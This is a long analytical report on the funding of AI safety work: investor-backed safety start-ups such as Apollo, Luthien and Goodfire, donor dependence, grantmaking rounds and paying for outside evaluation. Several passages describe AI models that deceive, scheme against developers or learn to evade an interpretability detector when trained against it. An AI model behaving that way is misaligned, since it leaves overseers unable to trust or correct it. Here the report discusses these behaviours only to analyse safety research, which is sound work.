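The harm done by the company's spending outside its mission is the hardest number to estimate. If the company spends 30% of its money on the mission and all its funding is new, it does less good than the charity once each dollar it spends on other things does more than about 36 cents of harm. In 2025, the main donors gave $566 million to AI safety, while venture investors put $190 billion into AI. If the donations undid all the harm from that investment, the average invested dollar did about 0.3 cents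 of harm. If they undid only a hundredth of the harm, the average was about 30 cents, close to the break-even point.

A safety company probably does less harm than the average AI company, and AE Studio points out that it may draw capital away from companies that ignore safety. But someone who thinks today's safety work offsets only a tiny fraction of the danger should be much more wary of safety companies than someone who thinks it offsets most of the danger.

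The comparison also leaves out what happens after the money runs out. Laing thinks companies may be five to ten times as likely to fail as charities, though Parikh doubts this is true when the two are equally ambitious. A company that succeeds could pay for its own safety work for many years and turn its founders into donors. Most companies won't do this, so the possibility raises their average result well above the typical one.

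### Which work has paying customers?

A company's mission share depends on what people will buy, so founders can't simply choose it. If the product reduces serious risks, the share could be close to 100%. A company that sells something unrelated to pay for theoretical research may struggle to reach 10%.

| Kind of work | Who might pay | Where customers pull it | Form that usually fits |
|---|---|---|---|
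| Security products | Businesses and governments | Towards everyday security problems | Company |
| Testing | Labs, businesses that use AI, governments | Towards measuring and improving capabilities | Either, depending on who pays |
| Interpretability tools | Labs and businesses that run AI models | Towards quick fixes for current models | Company for tools, charity for open research |
| Basic theory | Almost nobody | Away from theory | Charity or university |
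| Policy advocacy | Almost nobody | Towards clients' interests | Charity |

Security has the clearest market, because businesses already buy protection against hackers. Hobbhahn notes that IT security is about 5–10% of the size of the IT market, and thinks AI safety could become similarly large as AI takes over more of the economy. Some work serves both security and safety. For example, access controls that stop a dishonest employee may also restrain a misaligned AI agent. Monitoring AI agents is close to security work, and Hobbhahn considers it the most promising safety product, though he wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet confirmed this in practice.

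A company can also sell testing. The founder at Coordinal found it hard to think of large markets for important safety work outside cybersecurity and testing. But there are only a few frontier labs to sell to, and Manifund advises organisations that want to be watchdogs against taking the labs' money.

It is less clear whether a charity or a company should develop interpretability tools. Several companies sell them, and Hobbhahn expects many of the methods to work on different kinds of AI model. One commenter on the Coordinal post called interpretability an obvious choice for a start-up, provided that it really improves understanding and doesn't just seem to. Customers may not be able to tell the difference, so strong sales would be weaker evidence of progress in interpretability than in security.

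A team that doesn't know whether its research will sell could put off the decision. Hobbhahn proposes that funders pay for six months of exploration, after which the money would become either a donation or an investment. Donors can also pay for particular projects inside a company. Coefficient allowed such grants in a call for proposals, which Granted AI republished, but expected them to be fairly rare for logistical reasons.

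Basic theoretical research has almost no customers, because anyone can use a published proof without paying for it. Hobbhahn, who favours companies for some safety work, says that theoretical research groups such as MIRI and ARC should probably not become companies.

He reaches a similar conclusion about AI governance, except for consultancies that help companies or governments manage AI. A company might pay a consultant to improve its internal rules, but it is unlikely to pay one to campaign for stricter laws against it. Advocates could create business for other safety organisations, for example by winning a law that requires outside testing, but they would still need donors themselves.

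## What have investor-funded safety start-ups done with the money?

Apollo Research, Luthien and Goodfire are young safety companies, and all three are public benefit corporations. Apollo and Luthien began as nonprofits. Goodfire has always been a company, and has raised $207 million over three rounds to build tools for understanding what happens inside AI models.

### Apollo Research's conversion

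When Apollo started in May 2023, it planned to break deception by AI models into its component concepts and skills and measure each one. It also wanted to help labs avoid deploying deceptive models and to show lawmakers how models can fail (Apollo Research, 2023). It worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts donations for a project and takes legal responsibility for it.

Apollo relied on donors at first. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700, which followed the start-up grant of about $1.5 million. At $200,000 per person, the two grants would pay 19 people for about a year. By December 2024 Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute. But it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year over the long term, and its leaders were spending much of their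 time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

Apollo Research didn't mention this problem when it announced its conversion in January 2026. It gave three reasons for becoming a company: demand for its tests was growing, it thought safety research had fallen so far behind that it needed to become much larger, and it expected AI safety to become a big market that it could help shape. The difficulty of finding large, regular donations probably mattered too. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company, and had told the foundations it dealt with, so the change itself is poor evidence of mission drift.

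The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take, but the announcement doesn't give the amount.

Apollo also reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The second will join if the board grows from three seats, its size at the time of the announcement, to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes at either size, and the announcement mentions no veto. They can raise objections that an ordinary director might feel obliged to keep quiet about, but the other directors can outvote them. Anthropic's trust appoints a larger share of Anthropic's board.

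Apollo's main product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, Watcher treats these agents much as an IT department treats staff phones and laptops that it doesn't trust. Managers set rules for the whole organisation, and the software monitors each agent in real time. A job advertisement, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, describes Watcher as one of the few security products that also tackle misalignment, such as agents that deceive their users or undermine oversight.

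Watcher is close to the kind of product Hobbhahn had recommended, and it carries the risk he had described, because most companies will buy it to stop agents from leaking data or breaking things. If customers keep asking for better data protection and never for better detection of deception, Apollo will find it hard to justify spending their money on detecting deception.

Apollo has continued its research so far, and has kept it separate from the product team. In May 2026 it was hiring for its work on scheming, in which AI models secretly pursue goals of their own. In September it argued that outside testers need the same access as a lab's employees, because tests on finished models could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which began earlier in development. A company that had given up its independence to please the labs would be unlikely to campaign for this.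 But Apollo also earns money from evaluating models, and stricter testing would bring it more work.

### Luthien's quicker change

Luthien's conversion was simpler. Seldon Lab, a start-up programme in San Francisco that ran from January to April 2026, required Luthien to be a company. Luthien was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts. Businesses were also adopting coding agents quickly, and Luthien wanted to release products for that market as soon as possible.

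Apollo had to buy its intellectual property from the nonprofit, but Luthien's founders had assigned theirs directly to the new company. Luthien agreed with each donor separately on what to do with existing grants.

Its charter allows an outside body to elect a director who would guard the mission, similar in spirit to Anthropic's trust. Luthien has put off the appointment and set no deadline. For now, the protection comes from the founders, who have signed pledges to serve the mission and whose shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company:

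*founders' share of votes = 7 × share owned ÷ (7 × share owned + share owned by others)*

With the 36% stake that Carta found typical after a Series A round, Luthien's founders would have about 80% of the votes. Investors would find it very hard to make the company change direction, but nobody could stop the founders from doing so.

Luthien might have become a company anyway, but its case shows that a founder may set up a company because of a deadline, without ever concluding that a company suits the mission better.

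### What Goodfire has built

Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round in 2024 and described its purpose as "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". Less than a year after its founding, it raised another $50 million. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic among the others. In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million more at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

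Goodfire has spent the money on a team of researchers, some of them from frontier labs, and on a platform for examining and changing AI models. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute (a biology research centre) among its partners, and describes two uses for the platform. One is to control how models behave, and Goodfire says it has halved the rate at which a language model made things up. The other is to learn science from models that have found patterns people haven't noticed. By studying a biological model built by the company Prima Mente, Goodfire identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of illness) for Alzheimer's disease.

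The Alzheimer's work could be very valuable, but it does little to reduce the dangers of AI. It still fits Goodfire's founding purpose, which covers understanding AI systems for almost any reason. The broader a company's stated purpose, the harder it is to show that it has drifted. Apollo began by focusing on a specific danger, so outsiders will find it easier to judge whether it has drifted.

Goodfire has also kept publishing research that others can use. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that makes its models and training methods public, described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and had then tested fixes that kept the broader benefits of the training.

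Goodfire argues in two posts that the neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one test, it removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions seem to depend mostly on a small share of the activity, which leaves much less for people to explain. testingthewaters (2026), who reviewed the posts in November in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found the research well thought through but pointed out that nobody outside the labs can tell whether it applies to models whose designs are secret.

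This record suggests that investors don't always push a company to keep its research to itself. But Goodfire had plenty of money in 2026, and a company that is still trying to attract customers and researchers loses little by sharing its work.

### The dispute over training with interpretability tools

Goodfire said in its February announcement that it was putting more effort into training models. Its *Intentional design* explains the idea. Interpretability tools would predict what a model is about to learn from a piece of data, and engineers would then change what it learns.

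Some safety researchers think it is dangerous to train a model against an interpretability tool. Suppose a tool detects signs of deception inside a model, and engineers train the model to stop setting it off. The model can do this by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the tool can't detect. The tool gives the same reading in both cases, so the engineers can no longer use it to tell whether the model is honest. The post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* calls this kind of training the "Most Forbidden Technique".

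Goodfire's method is somewhat different. At each training step, it splits the planned adjustment to the model into parts that people can understand, then selects which ones to apply. This doesn't directly reward the model for fooling a detector. Whether the difference is enough is an open question that the post doesn't claim to answer.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research as a normal part of the field. FAR.AI and researchers in an Anthropic fellowship have also worked on it, and FAR.AI is a charity, so investors' money can't be the only reason people do this research. A commenter replied that critics were objecting more narrowly to the prospect of Goodfire selling such methods to frontier labs. In the commenter's view, researchers need to keep interpretability tools out of training so that they can use them to test the trained model.

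Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, answered critics on the forum LessWrong after a user asked, in *themanxloiner's shortform*, whether the $150 million round was a big deal. McGrath said he would support using the technique on a frontier model only with a strong solution to the testing problem. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, and agreed with a reader who thought that training was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits. One critic doubted this, citing Goodfire's marketing and conversations with people who had worked with the company.

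McGrath thought frontier labs were very unlikely to be Goodfire's main customers. He expected a lab to want exclusive rights, which would make a single deal so expensive that the lab would have a strong reason to develop the technology itself. Goodfire also couldn't build its methods into a lab's training system without revealing how they worked. But he didn't rule out selling to labs. He wanted to be able to offer them tools for monitoring finished models, and he said that a good safety technique is worthless if nobody uses it when it's needed.

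The critic expected a lab to buy the company instead, which would avoid most of these obstacles.

### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, and Sam Altman spoke to the start-up several times. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, links the talks to that summer's security breaches, which OpenAI's AI had caused for reasons its staff were struggling to understand. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

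The refusal could reflect commitment to the mission or ordinary ambition. A sale at $5 billion would have given investors in the February round about four times their money in less than a year, but a venture fund looking for a tenfold return would want Goodfire to reach at least $12.5 billion. Goodfire's investors could therefore have favoured staying independent for purely financial reasons.

Goodfire is now working with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that the company would let Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from the inside. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

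Apollo's role is closer to an outside inspection. It will send six people for four months and publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's alignment tests and also plans to report to both the public and the company, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has the same legal form as Goodfire and shares an investor with it, but its work is more like Transluce's, so what a company sells seems to matter more here than whether it has investors.

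The agreement doesn't prove that McGrath was wrong in February, since one partnership doesn't make the labs Goodfire's main customers. But he had mentioned monitoring finished models, whereas this work concerns training, which is what worried his critics. It could do a great deal of good if it finds problems that OpenAI would otherwise have missed. It could also go badly if OpenAI starts training its models to look good when examined with Goodfire's tools, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

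### How common is mission drift?

Critics who think that safety companies end up doing harm usually point to Anthropic. The case is important, but few start-ups have computing costs close to Anthropic's, so it is weak evidence about a company that sells monitoring software.

Most other safety start-ups have shorter public records. Hobbhahn's essay *The case for AGI safety products* mentions Irregular, which builds tests and products for AI and computer security, and Gray Swan, which combines security with attacks on AI models to find their weaknesses. It also lists the AI Underwriting Company, which sets standards and sells insurance against the risks of frontier AI. All three sell things that businesses already buy in other forms. This may be because founders choose existing markets, or because start-ups without one close before anyone lists them.

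Any list of safety start-ups is a misleading guide to how often they drift away from safety work. Companies that raise large rounds publish announcements, while a company that fails may just stop updating its website. One that drops safety for a more profitable product will probably stop calling itself a safety company, so later lists will leave it out. Both omissions make drift look rarer than it is. But people argue far more about one suspicious change of direction than about ten companies that carry on as before, which makes drift look more common.

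Former employees could fill some of the gaps, but only if they are free to talk. In themanxloiner's thread, the critic said that Goodfire had asked staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, some of which were secret. McGrath replied that its standard contracts no longer included such terms and declined to discuss the details. Dropping the terms is an improvement, but it doesn't by itself release people who have already signed.

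Even a complete list would not show what investors had caused, because charities change direction too. Apollo might have built its monitoring product, Watcher, as a nonprofit. Transluce, a nonprofit, built Docent, a similar tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and Hobbhahn thinks a company could have built it just as well. If in three years Docent is still improving at finding deception while Watcher has become an ordinary security product, that would be some evidence that customers or investors had pulled Apollo away from its mission. But with only two products to compare, a difference in leadership could also explain that result.

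### Investors with a charitable purpose

Several of these companies' investors also give money away. Macroscopic, one of Apollo's investors, makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million. According to Manifund, it used to be called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It invested in Anthropic's first two rounds under that name, so it has been buying shares in safety companies since 2021.

Halcyon Futures makes both grants and investments. It is one of the backers of the UK's Alignment Project, which has no shares to sell. A record of what happened to all 30 organisations and companies Halcyon has helped launch, including the failures, would be much better evidence about mission drift than a few well-known cases.

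A charitable investor may be more patient than an ordinary fund, but it usually invests alongside others. Goodfire's February round included Juniper Ventures, which had also backed Apollo, as well as Salesforce's investment arm and several large venture firms. If the company struggles, one patient shareholder won't protect it from the rest unless the contract or charter gives that shareholder extra power.

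Apollo's mission seats are a published example of unusual terms for a start-up, and investors still offered Apollo more money than it wanted. Investors seem to accept public benefit corporation status even more easily. In a comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, someone from the safety start-up Fulcrum Research wrote that no investor had seemed to care about its legal form in its first round, and thought the same was true of another start-up, Theorem Labs. These are only two companies, but the indifference makes sense if investors expect the form to change little about how a company behaves. Founders who want real protection should therefore probably ask for specific rights, such as board seats, while investors are still competing to invest.

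Some donors now offer amounts that once came only from investors. Coefficient Giving uses venture capital terms in Project Tailwind, its call for new safety organisations. Manifund lists three stages of funding: "pre-seed" ($200,000 to $2 million), "seed" ($2 million to $20 million) and "scale" ($20 million to more than $200 million). All three of Goodfire's rounds would fit these ranges. In late 2024 Apollo was struggling to find donors who would commit $1 million a year. A similar group starting now might raise enough from donors to stay a charity, though it would still have to decide whether to sell its work to the companies that want it.

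## How independent are organisations that live on grants?

A donor who pays most of a charity's budget can change its work without owning any part of it, because the charity needs the next grant. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) suggests testing dependence by asking whether another funder could become the majority funder if the main one withdrew. He thinks this would not be possible for many organisations that Coefficient Giving supports. Lewars advises wealthy donors for a living and tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

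### How donors influence work they don't own

Funders probably affect grantees' independence most through their choice of topics. Coefficient has been moving away from open calls, in which researchers propose their own projects. Muehlhauser explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient closed one such call so that staff could spend their time recruiting people to fill the gaps it sees in the field. People can decline to be recruited, but researchers who see different gaps now have one fewer open call to apply to.

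Donors also have influence when they do nothing. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" An idea dropped in such a meeting never becomes a rejected application, so nobody can count how often this happens.

Casual remarks can have the same effect. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains the forum LessWrong. In the discussion under *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, he wrote that people at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had discouraged him for years, mostly in chance conversations, from building grant programmes that could attract more donors. When he asked Open Philanthropy to fund one of them, Lightspeed Grants, it took six months to refuse, and he largely stopped working on the programme. Another commenter thought the refusal was natural, since Jaan Tallinn was already funding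 these programmes and was a more obvious backer.

Donors and recipients often know each other well. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and former employers who might apply, and update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can then ask for an independent reviewer or remove the person from the investigation. The policy also discourages staff from joining recipients' boards, as Holden Karnofsky did at OpenAI in 2017.

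These rules deal with favouritism, but they can't do much about the assumptions shared by a grantmaker and an applicant who have read the same forums for ten years. An outsider with a good idea may have to explain things that an insider can leave out.

### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said its leaders had taken on too many subjects to engage with each properly, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the recipients' work.

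A donor as large as Good Ventures can take away most of a small field's income by cutting a twentieth of its giving. Before the change, Good Ventures had supported much of the work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research charity. Another foundation agreed to pay for the charity's insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement funding.

Good Ventures made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and for reasons unrelated to the recipients' work, so neither the staff nor good work could have protected these recipients. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised to the recipients and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He also announced a higher bar for grants that would take up Good Ventures' time.

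Good Ventures had declined to fund work on whether AI systems could have moral status, but in October 2025 Berger reported that it had changed its mind. A researcher who had left the subject in 2024 would have done so about a year before the change. Good Ventures was also willing to consider more right-of-centre work on AI policy, case by case.

A commenter who was evidently Dustin Moskovitz said that making grants burdened him in ways beyond the money, and gave the example of his anxiety about retribution for his political work. He also accepted, based on Habryka's account of how people felt, that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", which he said he hadn't intended and would try to reduce.

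Habryka later gave a fuller explanation in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, an interview that TimothyTelleenLawton (2025) introduced as "pretty one sided". Habryka claimed that a project had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy did not take part in the interview but sent a written response. If Habryka is right, applicants were guessing what the staff would accept, and the staff were guessing what Moskovitz would accept. Both would tend to err on the safe side, so the funded work could be more cautious than Moskovitz would have required.

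Habryka's own case is a counterexample, though. He criticised these funders in public for years, and in 2026 Moskovitz still planned to back his new grant platform. But Habryka was well known and had Tallinn's backing, so a researcher with one grant and no public profile would take a bigger risk by criticising funders.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

SFF tries to avoid a single point of view by using several part-time evaluators. Each one estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollar and with each further dollar. Software turns these estimates into grant sizes, and the donors decide how much weight each evaluator gets.

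Applicants to SFF in 2026 could hardly have planned a budget around the funding estimates. Twelve evaluators took part, applications closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. After later revisions, the recommendations totalled about $63 million for 114 organisations, compared with an estimate of $14–28 million. The track for projects that support freedom was expected to receive $2–4 million and got $31 million, about half of the total.

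In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator who signed as Zach complained about SFF's process. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer, and he thought he hadn't read any application in full. He also described confusing new rules meant to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money. A second evaluator agreed, but withheld their biggest concern because SFF had suggested waiting for its final policy.

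Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, replied that it had received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, and that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50. It added that more than $8 million had already been paid out in April and May through faster "speculation grants".

The dispute over advocacy was more serious than the software problems. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the process had caused delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", according to Manifund. SFC had also declined to advance some applications that evaluators had recommended. It said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

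SFC asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says these opinions were not binding, although SFC at first wrongly told evaluators that the panel could veto grants. Four members, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, agreed to be named. The other five are anonymous, and SFC keeps each member's opinions confidential.

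SFC's motive was reasonable, since people who work in a field are well placed to notice when a project could do harm. But it chose organisations it had already worked with or recommended for funding. An applicant may therefore have lost a grant partly because a competitor for the same money disliked its approach, and the applicant has no way to find out.

In October SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received an early payment, but the donors would not pay the rest. Donors are entitled to choose whom they support, and a company might well drop a contractor for similar reasons. Still, other applicants have learned that they can lose grant money over what they say in public, even after evaluators have approved their work and the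 recommendation has been published.

### Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution

A large grant can give an organisation considerable freedom. Resolution had existed for only a month when it announced $160 million from Coefficient in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Neither condition concerns what the research finds. Resolution also counts evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result, so it could report bad news without failing in its aims.

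The grant conditions still encourage the organisation to grow. If it decided after a year that a small team of theorists worked best, it would hire fewer people and buy less computing, and so might receive less money. Investors put a stronger form of this pressure on start-ups.

Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Coefficient was comfortable making its large grant to OpenAI in 2017 partly because OpenAI had other big donors. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown results, but few funders could replace Coefficient. Of the others in Manifund's table, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give more than $160 million to the whole field in 2026. Resolution probably has a lot of independence while its current money lasts but will depend heavily on Coefficient when it needs more.

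Speed was part of the attraction. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and raising the same sum from five or six donors would almost certainly have taken longer.

### Coefficient's own case for more donors

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field relies on it too heavily. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), it said it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures still makes.

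Some of these opportunities exist because Good Ventures turns down good projects, such as the work of some conservative groups on AI policy. Others exist because Coefficient makes mistakes. It admits that it was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work. It also thinks the whole field is short of money. It estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024.

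To stay independent, many of Coefficient's best recipients want no single donor to provide more than a minority of their income. If a charity will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, every dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

That doesn't simply double the value of the outside donor's dollar, because Good Ventures would have spent its own dollar on something else. Suppose a dollar does *v* times as much good at this charity as in Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar is worth *v*, and moving the Good Ventures dollar adds *v* − 1:

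*value of an outside dollar = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1*

A charity 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant gives a multiple of two, and a charity three times as good gives a multiple of five. So Coefficient's range is plausible even if none of the charities are extraordinary. But the match adds nothing if the charity is no better than the marginal grant.

Coefficient doesn't show how it arrived at its range, and it has an interest in the conclusion. It said in Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it had begun to support other donors on a large scale, and by October 2025 it was advising more than 20 of them on AI safety. The article does also recommend Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise donors independently. But when a charity funded by Coefficient also receives money from a donor Coefficient advises, the second source still depends partly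 on Coefficient's judgement. The charity could lose both if Coefficient changed its mind about it.

### Has the money narrowed the field's questions?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and human extinction had merged into a single research community. They said its recruitment and research reinforce each other. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

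Open Philanthropy had paid for work of all four kinds. A student could hear about the danger from a career adviser, read forecasts of when it would arrive and enter a competition to help solve it, all funded by Open Philanthropy. The student might never meet anyone who thought surveillance or biased hiring software was the more urgent problem.

In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson objected to letting any one group of experts decide which risks count. They wanted safety research to consider the social settings where people use AI.

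Defenders of the donors can argue that they added questions to the research agenda and removed none. Karnofsky found only a few organisations working on catastrophic risks in 2016, and a grant to study deceptive AI models did not take money away from anyone studying bias. This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists' money crowded out other research. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the money drew attention away from other subjects, because students, journalists and lawmakers have limited time and a well-funded subject is easier to notice.

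Funders have also paid for a wider range of work than the critique suggests. SFF has a separate track for fairness, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the AI ethics researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman among its evaluators. But the fairness track received $8 million in 2026, equal to about 13% of SFF's main round and less than 0.5% of what the donors in Manifund's table expect to give that year.

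People inside the field also complain, often for the opposite reason. Ahmed and colleagues worry that the community is absorbed in speculative dangers, while Good Ventures' critics on the forums thought it had abandoned speculative subjects too readily. Although they would disagree about what to fund instead, both describe a field in which a few people's interests decide which questions get money, and Coefficient's account of its own blind spots supports that description.

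### Is it a coordinated campaign?

The political critique concerns influence over the public and the government. Its best-known advocate is David Sacks, the Trump adviser who said public distrust of AI was manufactured, but others made it before him. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technology experts for government.

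Donors' money also reaches the press. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is close to the AI safety movement, would spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on AI coverage by newsrooms and independent journalists.

The critics are right that people worried about AI pay for advisers and reporters as well as laboratory research. A coordinated campaign would also require something like a common plan or donors who tell recipients what to say. The record of 2026 doesn't look much like that, since SFC angered its own evaluators by refusing to support some advocacy, and Habryka built a rival to SFF.

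There is some coordination, however. Coefficient advises many of the field's other donors, and nine organisations gave SFC confidential opinions on other groups' grants. Coefficient also thinks right-of-centre policy groups do better with identifiably right-of-centre donors, and European groups with European ones. A critic could fairly call this an attempt to make one campaign look like several if those donors were only passing on Coefficient's choices. If they use their own money and judgement, a group that discloses them is accurately telling the public who supports it.

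Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI is harder to support. People can distrust AI because of their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's chatbots, without having read anything a safety donor paid for. To show that the claim is true, someone would have to compare people who had seen the funded work with similar people who hadn't.

### More evaluators, regranting and pooled funds

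Donors have tried several ways to spread decisions among more people. In July 2026, Habryka launched a grant platform that lets donors rank projects or the evaluators they trust (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). When two donors want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000.

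No donor or evaluator can block another's grant, which is the clearest difference from SFC's approach in 2026. Habryka still chooses most of the evaluators. They earn 2% of the money donors give on their advice, or up to $900,000 on the $45 million he expects the first round to grant. Because their pay depends on donors accepting their recommendations, applicants may still have to guess what donors want.

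Removing the veto makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. Lewars discusses the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful project can go ahead because just one of several funders, each able to act alone, misjudges it. If each funder independently has a probability *p* of backing the project, the chance that at least one of *n* funders does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. More funders also make it less likely that everyone overlooks a good project. The table assumes that each funder has a 5% chance of backing a given harmful project and a 50% chance of turning down a given good one.

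| Independent funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 3% |
| 15 | 54% | less than 0.01% |

Increasing the number of funders from one to five gets many more good projects funded, but a further increase to fifteen mostly adds danger. Lewars likewise argues for a handful of large funders who share information. In practice both effects would be weaker than in the table, because funders who hire from the same circles tend to make the same mistakes.

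Regranting gives individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement. Manifund's regrantors can approve a project in days, and everything on its platform is public. In 2026, donors had given $7 million through the platform by November, to about 167 projects, an average of roughly $42,000 each. SFF's speculation grants work similarly, with about 40 people each controlling $400,000 to $500,000.

This kind of funding is a good way to start something that a large funder would overlook, but it can't sustain a research group of 30 people. The money also still comes from the same source. A researcher who has convinced three of SFF's speculators to give grants would still be in trouble if SFF's donors stopped giving.

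A pooled fund does more to reduce reliance on a single donor, because it combines money from several donors before choosing recipients. Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The UK's Alignment Project does take company money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the £27 million total. Researchers funded by the project don't have to ask OpenAI to renew their grants, but the project itself may have to ask OpenAI to renew its contribution.

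Funders can also share applications. In 2025 SFF began passing its applications to the Effective Institutions Project, which makes its own decisions. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025), the project expected to recommend $5–15 million for SFF's applicants that year. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund and other programmes. Applicants can then be considered by another funder with almost no extra work, even if the first one refuses them.

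## Who can pay for outside checks on AI companies?

Only the company that built an unreleased AI model can give an evaluator access to test it. If that company also pays for the test, it controls the evaluator's access, income and chances of another contract.

The company doesn't have to threaten anyone for this to matter. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $10 million from a lab over the next five years, and thinks a harsh report would make it 20 percentage points more likely to lose that work. Publishing the report then has an expected cost of $2 million:

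*expected cost of a harsh report = added chance of losing the work × value of the work*

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on AI companies for fees, but they can still withdraw its access to their models. Without that access, it soon has little to publish or to show its donors.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, began with very little access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the labs. It also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further), and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary use doesn't.

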